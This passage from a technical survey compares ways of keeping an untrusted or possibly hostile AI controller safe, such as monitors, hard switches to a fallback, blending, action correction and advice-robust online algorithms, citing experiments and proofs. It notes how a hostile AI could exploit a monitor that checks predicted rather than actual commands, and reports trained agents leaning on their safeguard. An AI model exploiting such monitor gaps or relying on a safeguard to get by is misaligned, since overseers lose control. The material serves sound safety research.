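A controller with internal memory also needs that memory set carefully when it takes over. For instance, it may keep a running total of past errors, which can be badly out of date by then. *On Controller Initialization in multivariable Switching* shows that setting the memory carefully at the switch can suppress most of the resulting disturbance.

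The strongest guarantee comes from a single energy-like measure V that falls under both controllers, known as a *common Lyapunov function*. If V is also convex, it falls under every blend:

V(blend) ≤ λ·V(after AI) + (1 − λ)·V(after fallback) < V(now)

The machine is then stable no matter how often control switches or what weights are used to mix the outputs. No such measure exists for the greenhouse, because if one did, alternating between the controllers would be stable. Shorten and colleagues note that even when one exists, its shape can be arbitrarily complicated, which makes it hard to find by computer.

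Engineers can't apply these remedies to an untrusted AI without knowing how it behaves. Most of the remedies also assume that the AI stabilises the system when it acts alone. Nobody can verify this assumption for a large neural network, and it is probably false if the AI is hostile.

### Actions that cannot be averaged

Averaging two actions makes sense only if there is a meaningful action halfway between them. For example, the average of braking at 2 m/s² and 6 m/s² is braking at 4 m/s². But suppose a program numbers its commands, with 1 for "save the file", 2 for "delete the file" and 3 for "copy the file". The average of saving and copying is then deleting. This result depends on how the commands are numbered rather than on what they do.

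Mixing two plans part by part can also fail. Suppose a tank has two outlet valves, and exactly one must be open. The AI proposes to open valve A and close valve B, and the fallback proposes the reverse. Both plans are safe, but if the system takes valve A's setting from the fallback and valve B's from the AI, it closes both valves and the pressure rises. Choosing between the whole plans with one coin toss is always safe, while a separate toss for each valve leaves both open or both closed half of the time.

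Combining two safe texts can also produce an unsafe one. If one doctor prescribes 5 mg twice a day and another prescribes 10 mg once a day, both daily doses are 10 mg. A text that combines the second doctor's amount with the first doctor's frequency prescribes 20 mg a day. Averaging the numbers also fails, because it gives 7.5 mg one and a half times a day, which adds up to 11.25 mg and which no one could follow as an instruction.

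Words themselves have no meaningful average. Computers store words as numbers, but the number halfway between those for "left" and "right" could stand for any word. A system can average the probabilities that language models assign to possible next words, but it still has to pick one word at a time, and a series of picks can combine parts of two sound instructions into a harmful one, as in the prescription example.

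### Checking the combined action

The monitor can make any kind of mixture safe by checking the combined action before the machine carries it out. If that action isn't recoverable, the fallback acts alone. The Simplex proof covers this case because the mixer and the AI together can count as one untrusted controller.

In the greenhouse, suppose neither error may exceed 10. Both start at 1, and the fallback alone never lets either rise above 4.5. If the fallback took over after the AI's first action, an error would reach 18.25, so the monitor rejects that action. If it took over after an equal blend, the largest error would be 11.25, so the monitor rejects the blend too. With λ = 0.4, the largest error would be 9.85, so the monitor accepts that blend. If the monitor considers only the AI's own actions, it accepts one after the fallback has acted for seven steps. The monitor keeps both errors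 from exceeding 10 whatever the pattern of switching.

The monitor has to check whether the fallback can still steer clear of the post. At 5 metres from the post it can, so a good monitor would let the robot drive straight ahead. The monitor would step in just before the distance to the centre fell to 1.93 m. A monitor that only checked whether the robot was touching the post would act too late.

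In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) apply this repair to a robot arm. A person and a planner each propose a position and orientation for the arm's hand, and the software blends the two. Another program then finds the joint angles that bring the hand closest to the blended target while keeping every link of the arm away from obstacles. The order matters because checking both proposals before the blend would not have caught the collision with the post.

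They compared this program with one that ignored obstacles and one that weighed closeness to obstacles against accuracy. In simulations and in a virtual-reality study with ten people, the hard constraint reduced the time the arm spent too close to obstacles and increased its smallest distance from them, without making it worse at the task. The guarantee is only approximate because the solver uses straight-line approximations of the constraints, which are reliable only when the arm moves a little at a time.

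A check can also reject a mixture that would have been fine. Trautman imagines a robot in a hallway where a crowd is waiting for a lift. The operator hears the lift coming and tells the robot to go straight ahead, because the crowd is about to clear. A collision guard detects only people in the way and rejects the command, so the robot creeps along the wall until the crowd moving into the lift blocks its path. Trautman's alternative avoids this mistake only if the robot's model already includes the possibility that the crowd will move.

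Some systems apply the check to a prediction of the mixture instead. *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (Sambhus, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial four-legged robot that carries out a fixed blend of its own command and a person's. The robot predicts what the person will do and chooses its own command so that the blend avoids obstacles. It had no collisions in 50 trials with ten people. But the researchers say they can't guarantee safety, because the person may not do what the robot predicted. They also let the program relax the safety condition, with a penalty, because otherwise it might find no solution.

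For the car at 40 metres, where the acceleration may be at most −2 m/s², this method would have the fallback compensate for the AI. With λ = 0.5 and a predicted AI command of +1 m/s², the fallback would brake at 5 m/s², and the blend would be exactly −2 m/s². If the AI then commanded +2 m/s², the car would brake at only 1.5 m/s². A hostile AI has an incentive to deviate from the prediction, so the monitor should check the blend using the command the AI actually sent.

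## What each response costs in measured performance

If a monitor checks every action before the machine carries it out, a hard switch, a blend and a smallest correction can all be safe. They may still differ greatly in how well they let the machine do its job.

The total performance loss depends on how often the monitor intervenes and how much each intervention reduces performance. Suppose one safeguard brings a car to a full stop once an hour, delaying it by 30 seconds, while another makes 60 small corrections an hour, each delaying it by half a second. Both safeguards then delay the car by 30 seconds an hour.

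A safeguard that is active during training also changes what the AI learns. It doesn't have this effect when engineers add it to an AI that someone else has already trained, as they often would with an untrusted controller.

Most direct comparisons are between switching and correcting. None of the experiments in this section tests a weighted average of two commands, so the measured evidence on blending still comes mainly from the Vanderbilt car and shared autonomy.

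### Overriding one robot or all of them

Black-Box Simplex falls back on a plan the monitor has already checked. Sheikhi and colleagues tested it on groups of 11 to 16 simulated robots. The robots started at rest, evenly spaced around a circle, and each had to reach the opposite side without colliding. Each run lasted 200 steps, or one minute of simulated time.

In the original design, the monitor rejects the whole group's new plan if any two robots would collide, and every robot then follows the stored plan. The researchers compared this with a method they call *command blending*:

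1. The monitor checks the new plan for the whole group.
2. If it finds a collision, it returns one of the robots involved to its part of the stored plan. The others keep their new commands.
3. It checks the combined plan, and returns another robot to the stored plan if there is still a conflict.
4. It stops as soon as a combined plan passes. In the worst case, all the robots follow the stored plan.

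The table shows the share of robots that reached their goals or came very close:

| Robots | All switch together | Only some switch |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 41.67% | 100% |
| 12 | 8.33% | 99.17% |
| 13 | 0% | 93.85% |
| 14 | 0% | 87.50% |
| 15 | 0% | 80.00% |
| 16 | 0% | 59.06% |

Despite its name, command blending has each robot follow either its new commands or its stored ones, not an average of the two. The monitor then checks the combination again. The result therefore supports switching only the robots that need it, but it isn't evidence for or against giving the AI and the fallback partial weight over the same robot.

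Switching all the robots together reduces performance because a single conflict interrupts the whole group. Suppose each of 13 robots independently has a 2 percent chance of needing an override at each step. If they all switch together, every robot loses its new commands in about 23 percent of steps (1 − 0.98¹³).

The fallback made this worse because it pushed the robots out of the circle, while the main controller tried to take them across. After a few steps, the robots were far enough apart for the monitor to accept the main controller's commands again. They turned back towards the crowded centre, the monitor rejected the next plan, and the cycle repeated. Sheikhi and colleagues compare this to a *livelock*, a state in which a system stays busy but makes no progress. With 13 robots, the average final distance from the goal was 31.78 units. If the circle was the same size as in their earlier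 tests, the robots had started only 20 units away.

The researchers report 20 runs for each setting, but some of the figures for full switching don't fit that number. With 11 robots, the average and standard deviation match 5 completely successful runs out of 12. With 12 robots, they match 1 out of 12. The ranking is clear either way, and the pattern suggests that in each run under full switching, either the whole group arrived or no robots did.

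Selective switching needs more computation, since the monitor may have to repeat its check for each robot. Sheikhi and colleagues add that the method may not suit tasks that all the robots must complete together or not at all.

### Replacing an unsafe action or correcting it

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares three ways to keep a single machine from taking unsafe actions. *Action projection* changes an unsafe action as little as needed to make it safe. *Action replacement* discards the AI's action and substitutes a safe one that need not resemble it. *Action masking* lets the AI choose only from safe actions.

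The tasks were to balance a pendulum and to stabilize a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. The researchers used five learning algorithms: TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO. They trained each combination ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. All the methods used the same set of safe states, so differences in monitor quality did not affect the comparison of responses.

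No method violated the safety limits. The pendulum task was too easy to show clear differences between the methods. On the quadrotor task, replacement earned more reward on average than projection or masking and intervened less often. The next table shows how the trained quadrotor controllers performed in use. Rewards closer to zero are better, and the percentages are the share of steps in which the safeguard changed the action.

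| Learning algorithm | Nearest safe action | Random safe action |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.31 (47%) | −0.39 (23%) |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.34 (46%) | −0.13 (2%) |
| TD3 | −0.25 (26%) | −0.19 (12%) |
| DQN | −0.09 (12%) | −0.05 (0%) |
| SAC | −0.20 (52%) | −0.15 (5%) |

Correcting to the nearest safe action outperformed replacement only when the algorithm was continuous PPO. Across the five algorithms, correction intervened in about 37 percent of steps and replacement in about 8 percent.

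A random safe action can perform better than projection, which picks the safe action closest to the one the AI proposed. Krasowski and colleagues explain that projection puts the machine right at the edge of what is allowed, which often leaves few safe actions at the next step. After several unsafe proposals in a row, hardly any remain.

In the car example, a milder first response leads to harsher braking soon afterwards. At 40 metres, the barrier condition allowed accelerations between −6 and −2 m/s². The nearest permitted action to the AI's is −2, while a random permitted action averages −4. If the car can change its command only every half second, it may choose only between −6 and −5.9 after braking at −2, but anything from −6 to −3.7 after braking at −4.

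Small numerical errors at the edge of the safe region also left the optimisation without a solution, so the researchers sometimes needed a fail-safe controller anyway. They suggest that future methods correct the action to a point slightly inside the region. Projection also affects training, because the AI tries actions at the edge far more often than those in the middle, whereas random replacement spreads the AI's attempts evenly over the safe actions.

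This benchmark is weaker evidence for Simplex than its headline result suggests, because the main comparison used random safe actions, whereas a Simplex system hands over to a fixed fallback. A fixed fail-safe controller, tested separately, had a much smaller advantage. It earned −0.27 with continuous PPO, −0.34 with discrete PPO and −0.26 with TD3, almost the same as projection. However, in work on energy systems that the paper surveys, Ceusters and colleagues found that a fixed fail-safe did better than random replacement, so which of the two does better may depend on the task.

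Performance also depended on how the AI learned from interventions. When the researchers deducted a small penalty each time the safeguard acted, replacement and projection both performed better on average and intervened less. With the penalty, the fixed fail-safe did slightly better than projection for all three of the algorithms just mentioned. Krasowski and colleagues describe combining the fail-safe with the penalty as simple to build and among the best approaches they tested. They advise against projection unless engineers already have a suitable barrier function or predictive controller.

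Safeguards sometimes improved performance. Continuous PPO earned −0.86 and TD3 −0.90 without one, much worse than with any of the three methods. Discrete PPO earned −0.11 without a safeguard, about the same as with random replacement but far better than with projection. A safeguard's effect on performance therefore depends on how well the AI would have done alone.

### The price in computing time

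Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, separated two design choices that other studies often combine: whether the safeguard switches to the fallback or makes the smallest correction needed, and how it detects danger. An *explicit* monitor uses a formula for the safe states that engineers worked out in advance, while an *implicit* one simulates the fallback as the machine runs.

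In their simulation, a spacecraft approaches another from almost 10 km away. It has to keep to a speed limit that falls as it gets closer, and its main controller ignores the limit. The researchers averaged the computing time over 100 simulations and expressed it as a multiple of the fastest design:

| Response | Explicit monitor | Implicit monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 1.00 | 11.31 |
| Smallest correction | 3.25 | 13.33 |

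With an explicit monitor, the smallest correction took more than three times as long as the switch. With an implicit monitor, it took only 18 percent longer, because simulating the fallback took most of the time. Switching therefore saves little time when the fallback must be simulated anyway.

The explicit switch held the spacecraft at the speed limit, while both smallest-correction designs acted earlier and kept it just below the limit. The implicit switch "chattered", passing control rapidly back and forth between the two controllers.

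The fallbacks probably explain much of the difference between the two switches. The explicit switch's fallback chose a command that brought the spacecraft back to the limit. The implicit switch's fallback steered it towards a parking orbit, an ellipse around the other craft that needs no fuel to maintain. Like the robots' fallback, this took the machine away from its goal, and the main controller then turned it back. Dunlap and colleagues show only one run of each design and give no figures for fuel or docking time, so the chattering's effect on either is unknown.

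One proposal for spacecraft combines the responses. A safeguard that returns control quickly would handle ordinary problems. If that safeguard failed, or an operator wanted to investigate something odd, the system would switch to the fallback and stay there until it met a set condition. A last stage would put the spacecraft into a basic survival mode.

### Rare large changes and frequent small ones

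Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, used the same four designs to study learning. They trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, algorithm, safeguard and training method. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. After training, they tested each agent 100 times with the safeguard and 100 times without it.

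The spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from its target. It succeeds if it comes within 20 metres at less than 0.2 m/s, and arriving faster counts as a crash. The speed limit on the way falls from about 0.5 m/s at 150 metres to 0.24 m/s at 20. The docking results come almost entirely from PPO agents, since agents trained with SAC hardly ever docked. The researchers attribute this partly to rewards that the task's designers chose with PPO in mind.

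The clearest measure of cost in use comes from agents that had trained without a safeguard but with a penalty for breaking the limits. Adding a safeguard afterwards shows what it does to an AI that already behaves fairly well. In two-dimensional docking, the results were:

| Safeguard added after training | Success without it | Success with it | Interventions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit switch | 0.68 | 0.67 | 1.0 |
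| Implicit switch | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.6 |
| Explicit smallest correction | 0.69 | 0.68 | 135 |
| Implicit smallest correction | 0.76 | 0.78 | 138 |

Success changed by less than 3 percentage points in every case, and runs became at most about 3 percent longer. The corrections came more than a hundred times as often as the switches, yet neither did much harm. A count of interventions is therefore a poor measure of cost when the safeguards being compared respond differently. (The success rates in different rows come from different groups of agents, so only the two rates within a row are comparable.)

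The size of each change also matters. Among agents that trained with an implicit safeguard and no penalty, the switch intervened 137 times per run and the smallest correction 290 times. The average change was 2.19 for the switch and 0.83 for the correction, where 1 is the thrusters' maximum force in one direction. Multiplying the averages gives rough totals of 300 and 241. The correction made smaller changes but intervened about twice as often, so its total was only about a fifth lower.

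With a penalty for interventions, the totals were about 222 for the switch and 57 for the correction. These agents were trained with different safeguards, so the gap reflects differences in their learned behavior as well as in the response used.

Making the smallest possible correction can also sharply reduce performance. In three-dimensional docking, an implicit correction intervened at every step and reduced the success rate of agents that had trained without it from 0.80 to 0.03. The explicit version barely affected comparable agents, whose success rate was 0.89 without it and 0.88 with it. The failure therefore seems to come from how the implicit filter determined what was safe, rather than from small corrections in general.

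A safeguard can improve the performance of reckless agents. In one group of agents trained with neither a safeguard nor a penalty, only 27 percent of runs ended in a successful docking. With an implicit switch, this rose to 73 percent, probably because the safeguard slowed the spacecraft before it could crash.

### Agents that come to depend on the safeguard

An agent that trains with a safeguard can learn to let the safeguard do part of its job. Hamilton and colleagues call an agent *dependent* if it needs the safeguard to behave safely and successfully. To detect this, they looked for a large drop in success or reward when they removed it. The results for two-dimensional docking with PPO were:

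| Safeguard during training | Penalty for interventions | Success with safeguard | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit switch | No | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Explicit switch | Yes | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Implicit switch | No | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Implicit switch | Yes | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Explicit smallest correction | No | 0.96 | 0.23 |
| Explicit smallest correction | Yes | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Implicit smallest correction | No | 0.96 | 0.19 |
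| Implicit smallest correction | Yes | 0.95 | 0.77 |

Dependence is thus a risk with both switches and corrections. In the experiments, it didn't affect every agent, and whether it developed often depended on the random seed. Penalising agents for interventions made it less likely. With the implicit switch in three dimensions, for example, penalised agents did about as well without the safeguard as with it.

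A spacecraft that started 125 metres away and flew at the speed limit would reach the docking zone in about 311 seconds. Agents trained with a smallest-correction safeguard and no penalty took about 328 seconds, and the safeguard intervened in 88 percent of their steps. They had apparently learned to push against the speed limit nearly all the way and rely on the safeguard to hold them back, and they arrived too fast without it.

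Relying on the safeguard was efficient while it worked. Agents that had learned to avoid interventions took more than 500 seconds with the same safeguards. The penalty made them more independent but slower. If the safeguard will always be present, dependence may not reduce performance in ordinary operation, but it makes any failure of the safeguard much more dangerous.

Success rates also understate how much agents depend on the switch. Agents trained with an explicit switch and no penalty learned to dock but not to obey the speed limit. Without the switch, they docked almost as often (0.83 instead of 0.85) but broke the limit in about two-thirds of their steps. Penalised agents broke it about once per run.

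Hamilton and colleagues conclude that the explicit switch is the best of the four safeguards for training. They argue that a switch intervenes only at the last moment, which lets the agent explore more and collect more varied experience. A safeguard that makes the smallest correction starts earlier and keeps steering the agent away from the edge of the safe region, so its data is more repetitive. Agents trained with corrections reached their first successes sooner but then needed more practice to perform well.

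This conclusion may depend less on switching than it seems to. In Dunlap and colleagues' design, the explicit switch replaced the main controller's command with one that only restored the speed limit. Two researchers worked on both papers, and the later experiments probably used a similar fallback. For agents that trained without a penalty, the explicit switch's average change was 0.94, compared with 2.19 for the implicit switch and 0.91 for the explicit correction. The most successful switch therefore intervened late but made small changes. The implicit switch, which made much larger changes, produced some of the most dependent agents.

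In the explicit designs, no agent trained with PPO on the corrected actions docked in any test. Phan and colleagues had found much the same with their pendulum. Krasowski and colleagues also found that this method harmed PPO. They explain that PPO is designed to learn from data produced by its own current behaviour, which corrected actions are not. Algorithms that also learn from older experience, such as SAC, can make better use of corrected actions. Hamilton and colleagues found that agents trained without any safeguard, but with a penalty for breaking the limits, were consistently among the best. Such agents can break the limits while they learn, which is acceptable in a simulation but may not be on a real machine.

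### When the fallback hardly ever acts

A more recent experiment shows how little performance can be lost in use. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained controllers that choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. Longer waits reduce computing and communication, but may let the machine become unstable. If the monitor predicts that a command would take the machine past a set limit, a conventional controller takes over completely and acts at the shortest interval.

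The researchers compared the learned controllers with a classical method that uses a mathematical stability test to choose each wait. The average waits were:

| Machine | Classical method | Learned controller with fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.202 s | 0.397 s |
| Pole on a moving cart | 0.212 s | 0.308 s |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 0.080 s | 0.281 s |

After training, the fallback took over in only 0.04 percent of decisions on the cart, and controllers trained with SAC never triggered it on any of the three machines. At that rate, even an intervention that greatly reduces performance has almost no effect on the average. Training penalized the controllers heavily for every override, which is consistent with the earlier evidence that penalties make interventions rarer.

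Leaving out the safeguard shortened the average wait by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84. Since the fallback rarely acted in the finished systems, most of the safeguard's benefit presumably came during training, when it may have let the AI try long waits without each failed attempt ending in a crash.

The result depends heavily on the learning algorithm. PPO averaged a wait of only about 0.09 seconds on the pendulum. It either settled on the shortest possible wait or kept triggering the fallback. Haroon and colleagues think that rare, large penalties are easier to learn from when an algorithm can replay old experience, which PPO doesn't do. By contrast, Hamilton and colleagues had found that PPO benefited more from a safeguard than SAC did, but on a task whose rewards suited PPO. Neither study supports a general rule about which algorithm performs better with overrides.

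The low intervention rates also come from machines that only had to stay near a balanced position. A controller that has learned to do this rarely triggers the monitor. Interventions were far more common for Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot, which had to follow sharp corners.

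## Guarantees when the AI's advice may be arbitrarily bad

The measurements so far come from particular learned controllers, and a worse or hostile one could behave differently. Researchers who study *online algorithms*, which must make each decision before later inputs arrive, have proved bounds that hold for any AI. They call the AI's proposals *advice* and usually assume nothing about their quality.

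Two numbers describe how well an algorithm uses advice. Its *consistency* is c if its total cost never exceeds c times the cost of following the advice throughout, so this number matters when the advice is good. Its *robustness* is r if its total cost never exceeds r times the lowest cost possible with hindsight, whatever the advice. Always following the advice gives a consistency of 1 but no finite robustness. (Some papers define consistency as the ratio to the best possible cost when the advice is perfect.)

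### A data centre with an adviser

Suppose a data centre has 200 servers running, and each round it can change the number. Starting or stopping 100 servers costs 1, and so does every 100 servers too many or too few. The operator learns the round's demand before choosing, but not later demand. The fallback always matches current demand. In hundreds of servers, the demands are 5, 1, 5 and 5:

| Plan | Servers (hundreds) | Cost per round | Total |
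|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 3, 4, 0, 0 | 7 |
| Fallback | 5, 1, 5, 5 | 3, 4, 4, 0 | 11 |
| Absurd advice | 200, 200, 200, 200 | 393, 199, 195, 195 | 982 |

No plan costs less than 7, even with hindsight. An algorithm with a consistency of 1.5 and a robustness of 15 would cost at most 10.5 with the good advice and at most 105 with any advice.

This is a small case of *convex function chasing*. In each round t, the algorithm sees a cost function f_t, chooses a position x_t, and pays for the position and for the move:

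total cost = Σ [ f_t(x_t) + ‖x_t − x_(t−1)‖ ]

The position can have any number of coordinates. Each f_t must be convex, meaning the cost of a blend of two positions is never more than the same blend of their costs. The fallback must be *competitive*, meaning its total cost is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest possible. In the data centre, that multiple is 2.

### Why a switcher can pay three times

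Christianson, Handina and Wierman (2022) proved in *Chasing Convex Bodies and Functions with Black-Box Advice* that an algorithm cannot have both a consistency below 3 and finite robustness if it always adopts either the advised position or the fallback's. The theorem assumes a deterministic fallback that ignores the advice.

The proof constructs a hard case that can be pictured as 10,000 dials, all starting at 0. The penalty for moving is the straight-line distance. Each request fixes one more dial at +1 or −1, whichever forces the fallback to move by at least 1. The advice is to move immediately to a setting that satisfies every coming request, for a penalty of √10,000 = 100.

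A switcher that returns to the fallback for each of 300 such requests incurs a cost of at least 300, three times that of the advice. If it moves to the advised position instead, the move costs at least 100. The requests then stop changing, and the advised position drifts slowly away from the fallback's. Following it forever would cost more and more while the best possible cost stays fixed, so a robust switcher must eventually jump back to the fallback. In the main case of the proof, that jump costs at least 98. The last request then requires exactly the advised position, and jumping back there costs at least another 98. The switcher's total cost is nearly 300, and the ratio approaches 3 as the number of dials grows.

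Switching does worse because every switch adds the full distance between the two positions to the total cost. If movement added no cost, the algorithm could compare the two current costs each round and take the position with the lower one.

Christianson and colleagues also give a switching algorithm whose consistency can be as close to 3 as desired. It follows the advice until the advice uses up a budget, then follows the fallback until the fallback uses up its own, and repeats with growing budgets. An earlier, similar algorithm by Antoniadis and colleagues had a consistency of 9. In the special case where each round's permitted region lies inside the previous one, a single switch to a suitable fallback is enough for a consistency close to 1.

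### Moving only part of the way

Their interpolating algorithms can stop between the two positions. The simpler one, BDINTERP, applies when the advice and the fallback are never more than a distance D apart. In each round:

1. It adds up what the advice and the fallback would each have cost so far.
2. If the fallback's total is at least a fraction δ of the advice's, it adopts the advised position.
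3. Otherwise it keeps its relative place between the two positions, then moves towards the fallback by γ times what the advice cost in this round.

Suppose δ and γ are both 0.1, the two positions are 10 apart, and for now the advised position costs 5 a round while the fallback's costs nothing. After one round, the algorithm moves 0.5 towards the fallback. If the next request forces it back, the round trip costs 1, whereas a switcher that jumped all the way across and back would incur 20. If the costs stay the same, the algorithm reaches the fallback after 20 rounds, by which time the advised position has cost 100.

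BDINTERP has a consistency of 1 + ε, where ε = 2γ + 2δ, so here it is 1.4. If the fallback's total cost is at least 1, the algorithm's cost is also at most this multiple of it:

D + D/γ + (1 + ε)/δ = 10 + 100 + 14 = 124

With a fallback that costs up to twice the optimum, the guaranteed robustness is therefore only 248. This bound does not predict actual performance, but it shows how much worst-case protection a designer may give up to stay within 40 percent of the advice's cost.

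The other algorithm, INTERP, works at any distance and reaches a consistency of √2 + ε, or about 1.41, in Euclidean-type spaces. The √2 comes from right-angled triangles, whose two shorter sides together are at most √2 times as long as the longest side. For other measures of distance, the constant lies between √2 and 3. It is 3 when distance is the sum of the changes in each coordinate, and INTERP then has no advantage over switching.

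In one dimension, as in the data centre, the trade-off is better. Rutten, Christianson and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Online Optimization with Unreliable Predictions*, interpolate to get a consistency of 1 + δ and a robustness of 1 + 3/δ + 2/δ². Setting δ to 0.5 gives the 1.5 and 15 used above, while setting it to 0.1 lowers the consistency to 1.1 but raises the robustness bound to 231. They also prove that any deterministic algorithm with a consistency of 1.1 has a robustness of at least 5.

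A fixed weight is sometimes enough. *Online Conversion with Switching Costs* (2023) gets both guarantees from a linear combination, but notes that the same technique does not give bounded robustness in other problems. In a related problem, *Chasing Convex Functions with Long-term Constraints* (2024) shows that a fixed blend gives bounded but suboptimal guarantees, and replaces it with an algorithm that achieves the best possible trade-off.

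All of these proofs depend on the structure of the problem. BDINTERP has to calculate how well the advice and the fallback would each have performed if it had followed them from the start. It can do this for the data centre because demand doesn't depend on the number of servers. A robot that has followed a blend for a minute may be somewhere neither controller would have taken it, and it may have no way to calculate how well either would have performed.

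### When the positions in between are bad

Without convexity, a position between two good ones can be very bad. A pump might run well at low and high speeds but vibrate badly in between. Rutten and colleagues conclude that any reasonable algorithm for such problems has to switch between the AI's output and the fallback's rather than mix them.

They assume that each round has a single best position and that the cost rises by at least α per unit of distance from it. Their algorithm switches between the advice and the best position for the current round, using the accumulated cost of each to decide when. Its consistency is close to 1 + δ, but its robustness bound grows exponentially in 1/(αδ). They prove that every deterministic algorithm faces an exponential trade-off of this kind.

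For some values of α and δ, no algorithm can have finite robustness. For example, an algorithm can stay within 50 percent of perfect advice and have finite robustness if α is 0.5, but not if α is 0.2. A designer who wants to follow good advice very closely may therefore have to give up the worst-case guarantee.

Rutten and colleagues also show that, under mild assumptions, a robust algorithm that uses only its last position, the current advice and the current cost can do no better, up to a constant factor, than one that ignores the advice. This result also applies to convex problems, although their one-dimensional algorithm is an exception. To benefit from an unreliable AI, a safeguard generally needs a record of how the AI has performed so far.

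### Tossing a coin

The lower bound of 3 applies to deterministic switching. *Optimal robustness-consistency tradeoffs for learning-augmented metrical task systems* (Christianson, Shen and Wierman, 2023) showed that a random mixture can get below it. Its algorithm, DART, follows the advice with probability λ and the fallback otherwise. When the advice has a high cost compared with the fallback, λ falls, but more slowly if the two positions are far apart. With ε = 0.4 and positions 10 apart, a round in which the advised position costs 5 lowers λ from 1 to 0.95.

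DART changes position only as often as the change in λ requires, because tossing a new coin each round would cause constant jumping. For any ε above zero, its expected cost is at most 1 + ε times that of the advice. It doesn't need convexity, so it also works for choices that cannot be averaged.

If the costs are convex, the average of DART's random positions is an ordinary blend that costs no more than DART's expected cost. This answered a question the 2022 paper had left open, whether consistency can be close to 1 when the two positions can be any distance apart. However, the robustness bound grows exponentially in 1/ε. Christianson and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable in general, even for some convex problems, but they leave the Euclidean case open. If the distance is bounded, the cost is at most a multiple of the fallback's cost that grows only in proportion to 1/ε, plus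 a fixed amount that depends on the distance.

*Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* (Dallot, Emek and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler rule that turns almost any online algorithm into one that takes advice. For each decision, the new algorithm independently follows the advice with probability τ and otherwise makes the original algorithm's usual choice. It accepts only advice that the original algorithm might have chosen itself.

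They apply the rule to caching, where a small, fast memory holds k pages of data and loading a missing page costs 1. For k = 100, their bounds are:

| Probability of following the advice | Consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 20.7 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 100 |

The bounds hold over every stretch of requests, not just the whole run, which helps if the AI gets worse halfway through. But they limit only the expected number of page loads, and they include a fixed allowance of 2k, or 200 page loads. Each request causes at most one page load, so any stretch shorter than 200 requests meets the bounds however bad the AI's advice is.

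### Trust that can only fall

Guarantees are harder to give for machines with momentum, because each action changes every later state. A fixed blend of two stabilising controllers can be unstable, as the greenhouse example showed. Li and colleagues therefore let the weight on the AI's output fall over time but never rise.

The *adaptive λ-confident policy* starts with λ = 1. At each step, λ falls by at least a fixed amount, and by more if the machine's past behaviour suggests that the AI deserves less trust. If the machine reaches its target state before λ reaches zero, λ stops falling. Otherwise, λ reaches zero and the fallback has full control from then on.

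The machine provably always settles at its target if the fallback's model is accurate enough. The model is linear, and the part of the machine's behaviour that it omits must not vary too strongly with the state. Suppose the fallback removes 10 percent of the error per step and its commands are as large as the error. In the simplest case, the omitted part must then change by less than 5 percent of any change in the state.

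The theorem holds even for a poor AI because the AI's influence ends after a limited number of steps, but the errors can grow very large before then. If λ falls by 0.01 a step in the greenhouse, and nothing lowers it faster, the errors grow by a factor of more than a trillion trillion before they start to shrink. The greenhouse still meets the mathematical definition of stability. Lowering λ faster limits this growth but also ends a good AI's influence sooner.

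The guarantee on cost is weaker than the one on stability. Li and colleagues can bound the total cost relative to the optimum only if the AI is close to optimal. Several of the same researchers had earlier designed a policy for linear machines with a cost bound that held however wrong the AI's predictions were.

One test of the adaptive policy used CartPole, a standard simulation in which a cart has to balance a pole. The AI was one of four ready-made neural networks, and the fallback was a linear controller designed with values for mass and length that were about 50 percent wrong. When the pole started at a large angle, two of the networks became unstable, but the adaptive policy stabilised the pole.

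The other test used real data on electric vehicle charging. The network was trained on data from before the COVID-19 pandemic, when people charged their cars at different times because fewer of them worked from home. On days before the pandemic changed these habits, the adaptive policy earned about as much reward as the network. Afterwards it averaged 1,951.2, which was 27 percent more than the network's 1,540.3. This is good evidence that the policy copes with an AI whose training data are out of date, though nobody was trying to mislead the policy. It isn't evidence against switching, because neither test included a hard switch.

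A policy that never regains trust in an AI also keeps its weight low after a temporary problem has ended. *Learning-Augmented Control* (Li, 2025) lets the weight rise as well as fall. The AI predicts future conditions, such as disturbances, and the controller blends those predictions with standard ones before it plans. The controller adjusts the weight once it can compare the predictions with what happened. Total cost is near the optimum when the predictions are accurate and rises gradually as they get worse.

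This method covers nonlinear machines with safety limits, but it assumes much of the safety in advance. Li requires every permitted state to have an action that keeps the machine within its limits, and any action that is safe under one possible set of conditions to be safe under all of them. A wrong prediction then can't make an unsafe action look safe. The car on a wet road doesn't meet the second requirement, because braking at 40 metres is safe on a dry road but too late on a wet one.

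Control can also pass the other way, from the fallback to a learned controller. In *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026), the fallback acts whenever there is too little data to certify that the learned controller is stabilising. The number of steps it acts for grows only as a power of the logarithm of the running time, so its share of the running time shrinks. The proof is for linear machines and holds with high probability. It also requires the algorithm to design the learned controller itself, so it does not cover an AI from an unknown source.

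### Total cost and a single catastrophe

Most of these theorems limit only the total cost, so a controller can satisfy them and still cause a disaster. Suppose the lowest possible cost of a year's driving is 10,000, counting time and fuel, and each collision adds 1,000. A controller with a robustness of 3 may have a total cost of up to three times the minimum, or 30,000, so the theorem could allow it 20 collisions.

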